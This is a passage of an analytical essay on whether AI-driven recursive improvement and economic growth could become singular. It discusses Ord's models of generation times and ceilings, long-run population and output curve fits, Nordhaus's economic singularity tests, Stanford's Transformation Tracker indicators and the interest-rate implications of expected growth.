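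Whether growth is "singular" in Ord's sense is an exact question about infinity, and the answer can be a poor guide to how soon AI would reach any particular level. Calculating the growth in two of Ord's own examples shows this. In one loop, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation time shrinks too slowly for a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 after the first three trips and exceeds 10^619 after the fourth, at time 2.1. In the other loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity at about time 100.6, but one unit of time earlier A has risen by only about 460. With a ceiling at a million, the loop without a singularity would reach the ceiling almost a hundred units of time sooner.

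Solomonoff's 1985 example shows why the generation time itself is a better guide. Suppose AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to manufacture the chips. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and from then on speed doubles every month. Growth is then exponential, at about four-thousandfold a year, instead of ending in a singularity. The minimum also makes a higher ceiling take longer to reach. Without it, speed reaches any ceiling by month 48, but with it, a millionfold improvement takes until about month 62 and a trillionfold improvement until about month 82.

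Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a successor to the current chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software scaffold around itself in seconds, but this accounts for only a tiny part of AI improvement, and Ord expects the gains from it to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

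### Where the loop stops

Besides a minimum generation time, Ord lists several places where A itself could stop rising.

The highest limit is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A lower limit is the most intelligence that a given amount of resources allows. The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so if a galaxy's worth of resources would support a greater mind, reaching that level would take a very long time.

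Particular technologies may stop improving sooner. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network could be far worse than the best algorithm. A lack of training data may hold back even a very intelligent system in subjects that people seldom write about. Improvement could also stall before reaching any of these limits if the initial AI lacks an ability it cannot develop itself.

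Two intelligence explosions can therefore end at different levels, and either can end far below perfection. The lower ceilings, unlike the highest one, are temporary, because a new kind of chip or algorithm could start the loop again, much as a paradigm shift restarts growth in Olsson's theory.

Ord represents the slowdown by subtracting a damping term that is tiny at first and dominant later:

Ȧ = f(A) − f(A)²/K

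When f(A) = A, this is the logistic equation with a ceiling at K. When f(A) = A², growth stops where A² equals K, so a K of a million means a ceiling of 1,000. More generally, any term that starts near zero and grows to equal f(A) at some level of A produces a plateau there.

The damping need not come from approaching perfection. It could come from the strain of managing a system that keeps getting larger and more complicated. The cost of checking ideas, which *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* adds to a model of self-generating knowledge, is a brake of this kind. A simple equation, much cruder than the one in that paper, shows how it differs from a true ceiling:

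Ȧ = A² − v·A³

where v is the cost of checking. Growth stops at A = 1/v, and the whole path is identical to that of a hyperbola with a ceiling at 1/v. Anyone who saw only the path would have no means of telling them apart. But if someone halved the cost of checking, the plateau would double, while a limit on the ideas themselves would stay where it was. For AI this difference could matter a good deal. As Ord notes, much of its recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may level off where no such check exists.

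Putting a minimum generation time and a ceiling together, Ord describes an intelligence explosion in four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential at human speed |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | The generation time reaches its minimum | Exponential at machine speed |
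| 3 | A approaches its ceiling | The upper part of a logistic curve |

In the example with chips, phase 1 lasts a little under four years, and phase 2 lasts 15 months if the headroom is a million and 35 months if it is a trillion. With a headroom of 32 or less, there would be no phase 2, because speed would reach the ceiling before the generation time reached its minimum. The sequence also assumes that each cycle of the loop improves A by a constant factor, which Ord finds plausible but has no measurements to support. If each cycle instead added a constant amount, A would grow linearly in phase 2.

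### Infinite on one scale, finite on another

Economists can measure output in dollars, but researchers have no agreed unit for intelligence, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress looks exponential or linear. In chess, for example, the usual Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, which determines the odds of winning. If a chess program's Elo rating rises linearly, its underlying strength grows exponentially.

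Ord shows that switching between such scales can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can, such as switching from reliability to the number of tasks completed between failures. A system that fails at one task in a hundred is 99 percent reliable and completes about 100 tasks between failures. At 99.9 percent it completes about 1,000, and at 100 percent the number is infinite. A graph of tasks between failures would show a singularity when the system became perfectly reliable, while a graph of reliability would show an ordinary rise to a natural maximum. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description contained an infinity that later turned out to depend on the choice of coordinates.

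The evaluation group METR produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress, a time horizon based on how long people need for the tasks that a system can complete. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the benchmark's kind of task with perfect reliability. Other systems might still do much harder tasks, or do the same tasks with far less computing power. Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure, since even unlimited computing power might not help current systems with work whose quality nobody can score automatically.

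A ceiling can therefore exist on one scale and not on another. Reliability has a maximum of 100 percent by definition, but reaching it would not show that intelligence has a maximum. An AI system's score on a narrow measure could also go to infinity without the system becoming much more capable in general. The technology level A in an economic growth model is a different measure again, and it could rise by only a modest amount even if the number of tasks an AI system completes between failures went to infinity.

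### Measuring an acceleration

Evaluators have begun to examine whether AI research is speeding up inside particular companies. METR, for example, has published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. An invented case is the easiest way to see what such a measurement could reveal about a ceiling.

If an evaluator found that the growth rate of some AI capability had doubled, and could show that AI's own research was the cause, that would be good evidence that the loop exists. It would also be evidence that the capability was not close to its limit when the acceleration began. The strength of that second piece of evidence would depend on the equation. In the hyperbola with a logistic brake, the growth rate can double only if the headroom at the start is at least 6.8.

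The doubling would reveal much less about any ceiling above that. Without a ceiling, growth on this hyperbola doubles when A reaches 2. With a headroom of 100 it doubles at 2.02, and with a headroom of 10 at 2.35. No measurement of AI capability is nearly precise enough to distinguish these cases. In Ord's four phases, a doubled rate would fit the beginning of phase 1, but it would fit the end equally well if machine speed turned out to be only slightly more than twice human speed. The doubling could also be temporary. If AI tools made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, the rate of progress would double at once, and diminishing returns would then wear the gain away.

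More measurements of the same kind would help, but not decisively. Ord considers a capability that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date, although someone used to power laws would see a hyperbola. High or low returns over some range are therefore only limited evidence for or against an explosion. Near the threshold for an explosion, small differences in returns determine whether one occurs, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Similarly, the damping term that creates a ceiling can be too small to detect until A has covered much of the distance to it.

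AI is also easiest to train and test on tasks with a clear right answer, so progress on those tasks may overstate progress on other work. A ceiling on that other work could slow AI progress without affecting the measurement.

Ord thinks researchers should measure generation times as well as capabilities, and suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report how long their main training runs and later rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) take. If generation times stopped falling, that would suggest phase 1 was ending, but the remaining growth would not necessarily be safe or slow. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace for as long as the headroom lasted.

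## What very long growth records show: hyperbola, logistic or neither

Estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years, while measurements of AI progress cover a few. Since 10,000 BCE, population has risen about two-thousandfold and output about 46,000-fold. Researchers have fitted several kinds of curve to these records, some of which reach infinity within decades while others level off. Most fit the past half-century badly.

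### The forecast of infinite population

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to twenty-four published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that people also cooperate and copy one another's inventions, so a larger human population might grow faster. In their best fit the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people, which gives the hyperbola with φ = 1. With the constant that Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, quotes from their paper, the curve is

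N(t) = 1.8 × 10^11 / (t* − t)

where t* is Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.9 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 4.9 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.8 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2023 | 53 billion | 8.1 billion |

The forecast of world population was too low for more than thirty years. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that the forecast rose much faster than the population, which was a little over 8 billion on 13 November 2026.

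*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. On the hyperbola, it would have reached 30 percent by the middle of 2023. In 1994 the population was still ahead of the hyperbola, although its growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast was doing well.

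### Why a larger population might grow faster

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the hyperbola an economic explanation by combining two old ideas. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and since everyone can use an invention, technology grows twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that income per person stays near subsistence because better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer. If landowners receive a third of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. The population growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of technology, and therefore to population.

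Kremer tested this on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. The fitted line was

growth rate (percent a year) = 0.524 × population (in billions)

with an intercept too close to zero to matter. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when Kremer gave longer intervals more weight. The average rate was 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073 percent between the year 1 and 1600, so the acceleration began long before the industrial revolution.

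With 8 billion people, the line implies population growth of 4.2 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent. Kremer had expected the relationship to stop holding. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise slowly, and richer parents eventually have fewer children. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

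In this explanation, growth slowed because better technology stopped increasing the population, which weakened the feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas. It doesn't involve a ceiling on technology. Useful ideas might still be plentiful, in which case more researchers, human or artificial, could raise the plateau.

### World output as a random process

The most careful attempt to fit an accelerating curve is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). It uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which Roodman considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population is. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

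Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model chance operates at every moment. Loosely written, it is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is world output, s and B are constants, and δ is usually a slow rate of loss. B plays the part of φ in the simple hyperbola. A shock changes output, and the new level of output changes all later growth, so one plague can delay everything that follows. Simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BCE spread far apart. In a set of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and several have not exploded by 5000 CE.

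Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. With 2019 output as the starting point, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is correct, so it doesn't show how likely infinite output is.

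The median year moves between 2041 and 2060 in alternative samples, depending on whether the data begin in 10,000 BCE or a million years ago and whether they include every year after 1950. When the data begin a million years ago, early humans have a 97.8 percent chance in the model of never taking off. Roodman thinks one set of constants may not be able to describe the time both before and after language evolved.

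Most of the actual figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but Roodman had fitted the model to them. A harder test was to fit it only to the data before a given date and then simulate forward. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and in 1913 also lies above the 90th, even though the fits for those dates included the earlier surge. If the model were correct, three given results in a row would all lie above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand. The four results since 1990 are all low, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

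The gap has widened since Roodman wrote. On the fitted curve, growth equals 1/(0.55 × years left until 2047), which is 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026. To match the curve, output would have to reach about $130 trillion in 2026, compared with about $95 trillion if it had kept growing at its 2000 to 2019 pace, when it doubled.

### Natural resources and the end of infinity

Roodman also studied a model with several inputs: technology, capital, labour and human capital (people's skills). When output feeds back into all of them, the economy almost always either explodes or decays. Growth is steady only when the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, as Solow's classic model does with technology and labour.

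Roodman then added natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. In the simulation, the build-up of resources makes the economic take-off happen a thousand years earlier. The take-off then drains the resources, and output collapses along with them. Nothing in the model goes to infinity, yet the accelerating rise before the collapse still resembles history. Roodman concludes that infinities alone are not a reason to dismiss accelerating models as a class.

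The inference is fair, but the simulation uses illustrative numbers that Roodman did not estimate from the historical data. It also contains no limit on ideas. In the models of full automation, a fixed factor with a small share of income could not stop a singularity. Here the factor shrinks as output grows, which constrains growth much more. The simulation also holds constant the rate at which production damages resources, so people cannot respond by switching to cleaner energy or using less. A different response would change the outcome, and the historical series contains no information on which response to expect.

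### History as a series of growth modes

A hyperbola describes growth as one smooth acceleration, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as minor deviations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead models them as transitions between eras, each with a constant growth rate faster than the last. The economist Robin Hanson fitted this model to a series of world output by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC.

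| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Transitional, with no clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

A sum of these four exponentials fits with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. Part of the sum's advantage comes from having eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each exponential, while a hyperbola has three.

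Hanson prefers a version with only three modes, in which industry complements farming and the transition is slow. Its industrial mode doubles output every 6.3 years and overtakes the older mode only in 2020. Growth at that point should be about 5.5 percent a year and rising, halfway between the two modes' rates. World output has grown much more slowly, so this version also failed to predict the recent slowdown.

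If another transition resembled the earlier ones, output in Hanson's preferred version would double every one to two weeks. Hanson takes this possibility seriously but allows that the economy may be near fundamental limits, with no faster mode left. Two transitions to a faster mode are a very small sample from which to predict another. Roodman objects that a continuing series of ever faster modes would also end in a singularity, so the two views are closer than they look. They differ in that decades of steady growth between transitions are evidence against a hyperbola, but on Hanson's account they are normal and give very little indication of whether another jump is coming.

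To avoid the dispute, Davidson argues that even someone who trusts none of these models should give some probability to growth speeding up again, because it has sped up greatly over history. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how high that probability should be, and someone who knows only that growth has slowed since the 1960s could argue the same way for a further slowdown.

### A population peak in place of infinity

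Yakovenko, a physicist, returned to von Foerster's question with population data up to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, tripling about every three thousand years. Growth then accelerated slowly, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year jumped to about four times its previous trend, and population began to follow a much steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. The jump is consistent with Roodman's finding that nineteenth-century output broke with the earlier trend, but hard to reconcile with the work of Kremer and von Foerster, who fit a single curve to the periods before and after it.

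If population follows a hyperbola, a graph of 1/N is a straight line heading for zero. After 2000 the actual figures bend away from the line. To keep 1/N above zero, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

N(t) = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Here C is a constant and τ (tau) is 32 years. Long before 2030 the formula is almost the same as the hyperbola. Near 2030 it levels off at a maximum of 8.23 billion people, and then it falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

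Yakovenko judges the fit from graphs, in which the formula and the data nearly coincide from 1700 to 2023. The growth rates match less well. The curve's growth rate peaks in 1998 at about 1.6 percent a year, but the real rate peaked thirty years earlier at 2.1 percent. For 2023 the curve gives 0.6 percent, while the real rate was closer to 1 percent. Growth of just 0.7 percent a year since 2023 would have taken world population past the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion by the middle of 2026, so that maximum is almost certainly already too low.

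The date of the peak also depends heavily on the formula. Yakovenko notes that hyperbolas that reach infinity in 2040 or 2050 fit well up to 2000, but that this way of bending them cannot match the later data, though another way might. The formula also rules out a plateau, since population must fall once it has peaked. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko replies that a delay of a decade or two would be minuscule on the scale of human history, which is true, but the UN's date is more than five decades later than the formula's. In any case, a peak in population would not be a ceiling on technology.

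### Whether growth has already peaked

Output growth has slowed as well. According to World Bank figures, the world economy grew more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, although output doubled roughly three times in between. Earlier in the record, expansions of that size came with faster growth. On one reading, the growth rate peaked around 1960 and will now decline slowly as output approaches some limit.

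The slowdown is the best evidence in these records against extrapolating a hyperbola, but it is weaker evidence of a limit to technology. Growth fell by about two percentage points, and about one of those matches the fall in population growth. Some of the rest may reflect the end of rapid catch-up in countries such as Japan, which could grow quickly by adopting methods already invented elsewhere.

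The obvious curve with a peak in its growth rate, a hyperbola with a logistic brake, does not fit the data. When φ = 1, the growth rate peaks halfway to the ceiling. Population growth peaked in 1968 at about 3.6 billion people, which would put the ceiling near 7.1 billion, and the world passed that more than a decade ago. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate of output would peak at 35 percent of the ceiling. A peak in 1960 would then mean a ceiling at 2.8 times that year's output, but output has since risen about eightfold. If the growth rate did peak then, it has declined far more gently than this equation allows.

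The growth rate of a plain logistic curve is highest at the start and only falls, so the curve can't describe the acceleration before 1960, but it could describe the decades since. For example, if growth was 5 percent at 1960 output and is 3 percent now, at eight times that output, the logistic curve through these two points has a ceiling at 2.3 times present output. A power law through the same points has no ceiling, and each doubling of output lowers the growth rate by about 16 percent.

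| Years from now | Logistic (output now = 1) | Power law (output now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 40 |

Both curves exactly match everything used to construct them, but after a century one is four times as high as the other. More data points would help to choose between them, but yearly growth rates fluctuate with recessions and recoveries, and the curves differ little over the past sixty years.

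Work on productivity supports another curve with no ceiling. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) finds that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, across countries and periods. *Is Growth Additive* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) finds that Bayesian estimation selects the additive model even when that model starts with a low prior probability. The additive model also gives useful long-term forecasts, unlike the exponential model.

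Under additive growth, a technology level that rises 2 percent this year will have tripled in a century and will then be growing at 0.67 percent. The growth rate keeps falling towards zero, as it does near a ceiling, but the technology level, A, eventually passes any given value. The finding of additive growth bears more directly on technology than the other long-run findings, because population and output also depend on how many people and machines there are. For the distant past, Philippon describes productivity as a series of straight lines, with the yearly gain changing from one line to the next, which is closer to Hanson's separate eras than to a hyperbola.

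### How reliable the ancient figures are

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Most of this work relies on population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They drew on Roman and Chinese censuses for later periods and on archaeology for earlier ones. Roodman quotes their defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

The different series share much of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the book *What We Owe the Future*, finds that Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the centuries before 1500. DeLong took population from Kremer, who had also used McEvedy and Jones, and combined it with Maddison's income figures for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. On a page at Equitable Growth,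 DeLong warns that agreement among such estimates shows only that they are roughly the same, not that they are correct.

The income figures are even less reliable. DeLong noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, richer periods had faster population growth, and he used this relationship to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from an era when the world was escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for earlier millennia. The method also builds some of the link between growth and output into the data. In the resulting series, average income rises from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's estimates fall from $467 to $453.

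Roodman's own series also has this problem. For the dates before 1500 that Maddison does not cover, Roodman assumes that income moved in step with population, so average income in the series falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, when European incomes are thought to have risen.

Kremer replies that random errors in the population estimates would hide an acceleration rather than create one. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast. This makes low population appear to go with high growth, the opposite of what Kremer found. Roodman raised and lowered the old figures by their margins of uncertainty, which are up to 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, and the median year of infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. Kremer also has evidence that does not depend on the world totals. Among regions that had no contact with one another before 1500, those with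 more land, and so presumably more people, developed technology faster.

These replies make it hard to doubt that growth sped up over the very long run, but they are less helpful on the shape of the acceleration. Kremer's argument covers random errors, and an error that one historian made and three others copied is not random. A smooth hyperbola and a series of steps between separate eras differ mostly in when changes happen between widely spaced dates, and the first two dates in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart.

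### Why old data cannot locate a distant ceiling

Even perfect ancient figures would not help to find a ceiling far above the present level. On a logistic path the growth rate is g·(1 − A/Ā), so a ceiling slows growth in proportion to the fraction of it already reached. World output in 10,000 BCE was 1/46,000 of today's. If output followed such a path, any ceiling above today's level would have lowered growth at that time by less than one part in 46,000. The long record can therefore help to estimate how growth responded to size, but almost all the information about a ceiling is in the most recent data.

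That part is not informative either if the headroom is large. With underlying growth of 2 percent a year, the ceiling lowers current growth as follows.

| Headroom | Current growth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 1.998% |
| 10,000 | 1.9998% |

Headrooms of 100 and 10,000 imply annual growth rates that differ by 0.02 percentage points. Roodman's data have error margins of about 5 percent for world population in 1900 and 1 percent for 2000. Errors of that size change the century's average annual growth rate by about 0.05 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two headrooms, and technology is far harder to measure than population.

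Waiting another century would do little to show whether technology has a ceiling. With a headroom of 100, technology after a century is only about 6 percent below the exponential path. That gap might be measurable, but nobody knows the underlying rate g independently, and exponential growth at 1.94 percent with no ceiling would reach the same level. Economists would have to see growth slowing within the century to tell the cases apart, and the average rate would fall only from 1.97 percent in the first fifty years to 1.91 percent in the next fifty. Wars, recessions and changes in how statisticians count output all have larger effects.

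A ceiling becomes visible in growth rates once technology reaches about a tenth of its maximum level, when a logistic brake reduces underlying growth by a tenth. With growth of 2 percent a year and a ceiling 10,000 times the starting level, this would take about 345 years. If growth accelerated along a hyperbola instead, the effect would appear sooner, but only shortly before growth peaked. With a starting rate of 2 percent and a ceiling 100 times the starting level, the brake would reduce growth by a tenth in year 46, when technology was growing 18 percent a year, and the growth rate would peak about five years later.

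## Tests for an approaching singularity in economic statistics

Ancient data cannot locate a distant ceiling, but recent economic statistics are far more precise, and economists have searched them for signs that growth is about to accelerate. In the best-known search, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) derived a list of signs from a growth model and compared each with American data. He replaced two of the signs in a revision (Nordhaus 2017) and published the final version in a journal (Nordhaus 2021). He dates the singularity to the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and does not use the term to mean infinite output.

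### How information could take over the economy

Between 1940 and 2014 the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year. Nordhaus argues that this need not speed up the whole economy, because people can't eat electronic output, and making things takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. What matters is how easily information can replace those other inputs. The model is

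Y = F(A·K, L), with K̇ = s·Y − δ·K

Here K is information capital, such as computers and software, L stands for every other input, and A is the technology level of capital alone. Output then grows at

g_Y = a·(g_A + s·Y/K − δ) + (1 − a)·n

where a is capital's share of income, g_A the growth rate of A, and n the growth rate of L. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between K and L. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero, and in the end output grows no faster than the labour force, however fast computers improve. If σ is exactly 1, the share is constant and growth is steady. If σ is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent, output becomes proportional to A·K, and growth speeds up without limit.

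This is a Type I explosion, with finite output at every date, and it does not require self-improving AI. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 paper, points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25, capital-augmenting technology (A) improves 10 percent a year and labour is constant. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income is approaching zero. Capital's share rises slowly because the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows only in proportion to (A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), and the exponent here is 0.2. For capital's share to go from 35 to 80 percent, the ratio has to rise 7.4-fold, so A·K/L has to rise about 23,000-fold.

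The timing depends on the starting point. Suppose the economy saves 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the capital stock is worth three years' output, and capital earns 35 percent of income. Growth passes 20 percent after 50 years, when capital's share of income has risen to 75 percent.

Nordhaus also considers whether consumers spend a rising share of their income on goods that get cheaper quickly, which would make total consumption grow faster. In American data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, that share has fallen, though this slows growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a rising share could not produce a singularity, because consumption would never grow faster than its fastest-improving sector.

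### Six tests

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive; 80% around 2100 |
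| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information's share of capital | Rising towards 100% | About 5% in 1960, 10% in 2012 | Positive; 80% over a century away |
| Unmeasured productivity | Fast productivity growth in industries that use computers | No general acceleration, 1987–2014 | Negative |

The elasticity of substitution matters most in the theory, but its value is the least certain empirically. Nordhaus cites estimates from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08, above the threshold of one, if technical progress favours neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 to 0.75, below the threshold, if it has steadily favoured one of them.

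One of the two crossing dates comes from capital's share of income. If the American share kept rising at its pace since 2000, 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus calls this projection primitive. He also regards the rise as an upper bound, because he counts all income other than pay as capital's, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. But in the 50-year example above, capital's share rises by 0.53 points in the first year, only slightly more than the American figure. A rise of this size therefore fits an explosion 50 years away about as well as a drift with some other cause.

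Information processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6 percent of private fixed assets in 1960 and 10.1 percent in 2012. At that growth rate, their share would take about 140 years to reach 80 percent.

Nordhaus's last test addresses a claim by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus argues that if the computers used by airlines, for example, were improving faster than the statistics showed, airlines would have unexplained productivity growth. Among well-measured industries, only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8 percent a year.

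Mismeasurement of consumers' own purchases could still hide some productivity growth. These purchases were about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Nordhaus calculates that understating their improvement by 10 percent a year would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 percent a year. The correct figure is ten times larger, 0.25 percentage points, or a quarter of measured growth in 2000–2014. That would be a serious statistical error, but not large enough to hide a singularity.

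Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Four tests were negative or ambiguous, and two were weakly positive but implied a date a century or more away. The 2021 version calls this conclusion tentative and offers the tests as an early warning.

### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now runs a regular version of the exercise, the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines its target as a technology-driven change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The main example is an economy in which the need for labour no longer limits output.

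For each of 12 indicators, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then simulates many paths after 2019 on which the trend has stopped and the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 level. The lab compares the indicator's latest one-year average with these paths. It rates an average at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of transformation, from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral. The ratings as of 1 July 2026 were as follows.

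| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in labour productivity and in energy use; capital's share of the full cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
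| Contradictory | None |

The two cost shares measure what capital earns across the whole supply chain. If the share reached 100 percent in an industry, machines there would make machines with no human labour at any stage. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

The tracker places six of its 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups, whereas chance alone would put about 2.4 there if nothing had changed since 2010. This excess is weaker evidence than it appears because the indicators overlap and the lab deliberately counts any trend that continued after 2010 as evidence. As a result, both strong ratings go to series that the lab describes as continuing a historical upward trend. These series are also successors of the two tests that were positive for Nordhaus. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and in an earlier version of the page it wrote that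 the indicators are consistent with an explosive takeoff but "not necessarily proof" of one.

The tally had changed slightly by May, when Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counted seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The project's overview page, which includes survey data from July, still reports no decisive evidence.

The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It left out the elasticity because it considers timely estimates too hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because the standard accounts by definition omit it, though the lab plans to add its own measure of what consumers gain from free digital goods. It left out the capital-output ratio because it considers the expected direction ambiguous. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise as information capital accumulates, while the lab thinks it might rise at first but would eventually fall as each unit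 of capital produced more.

Part of the disagreement is about units. Nordhaus counts capital in efficiency units, A·K, so a computer twice as fast is twice as much capital. In these units, the capital-output ratio in his model rises until capital has taken over production, then stays constant. If capital is instead measured by what it cost to build, the ratio eventually falls in proportion to 1/A. In the 50-year example, it drops from 3 to about 0.9. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio as a negative result, but it would fit a growth explosion if capital is measured at cost.

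### What interest rates should show

Interest rates are the only indicator on the list that depends directly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives it as one of two reasons for tracking real interest rates, the other being that capital would earn more.

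The usual formula in growth theory is

r = ρ + θ·g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in consumption, and θ (theta) is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Now suppose that people become certain growth will jump to 30 percent in five years. The ten-year rate goes to 17 percent. If they think there is an even chance, it goes to 7.7 percent, and if they think the chance is one in ten, to 3.8 percent.

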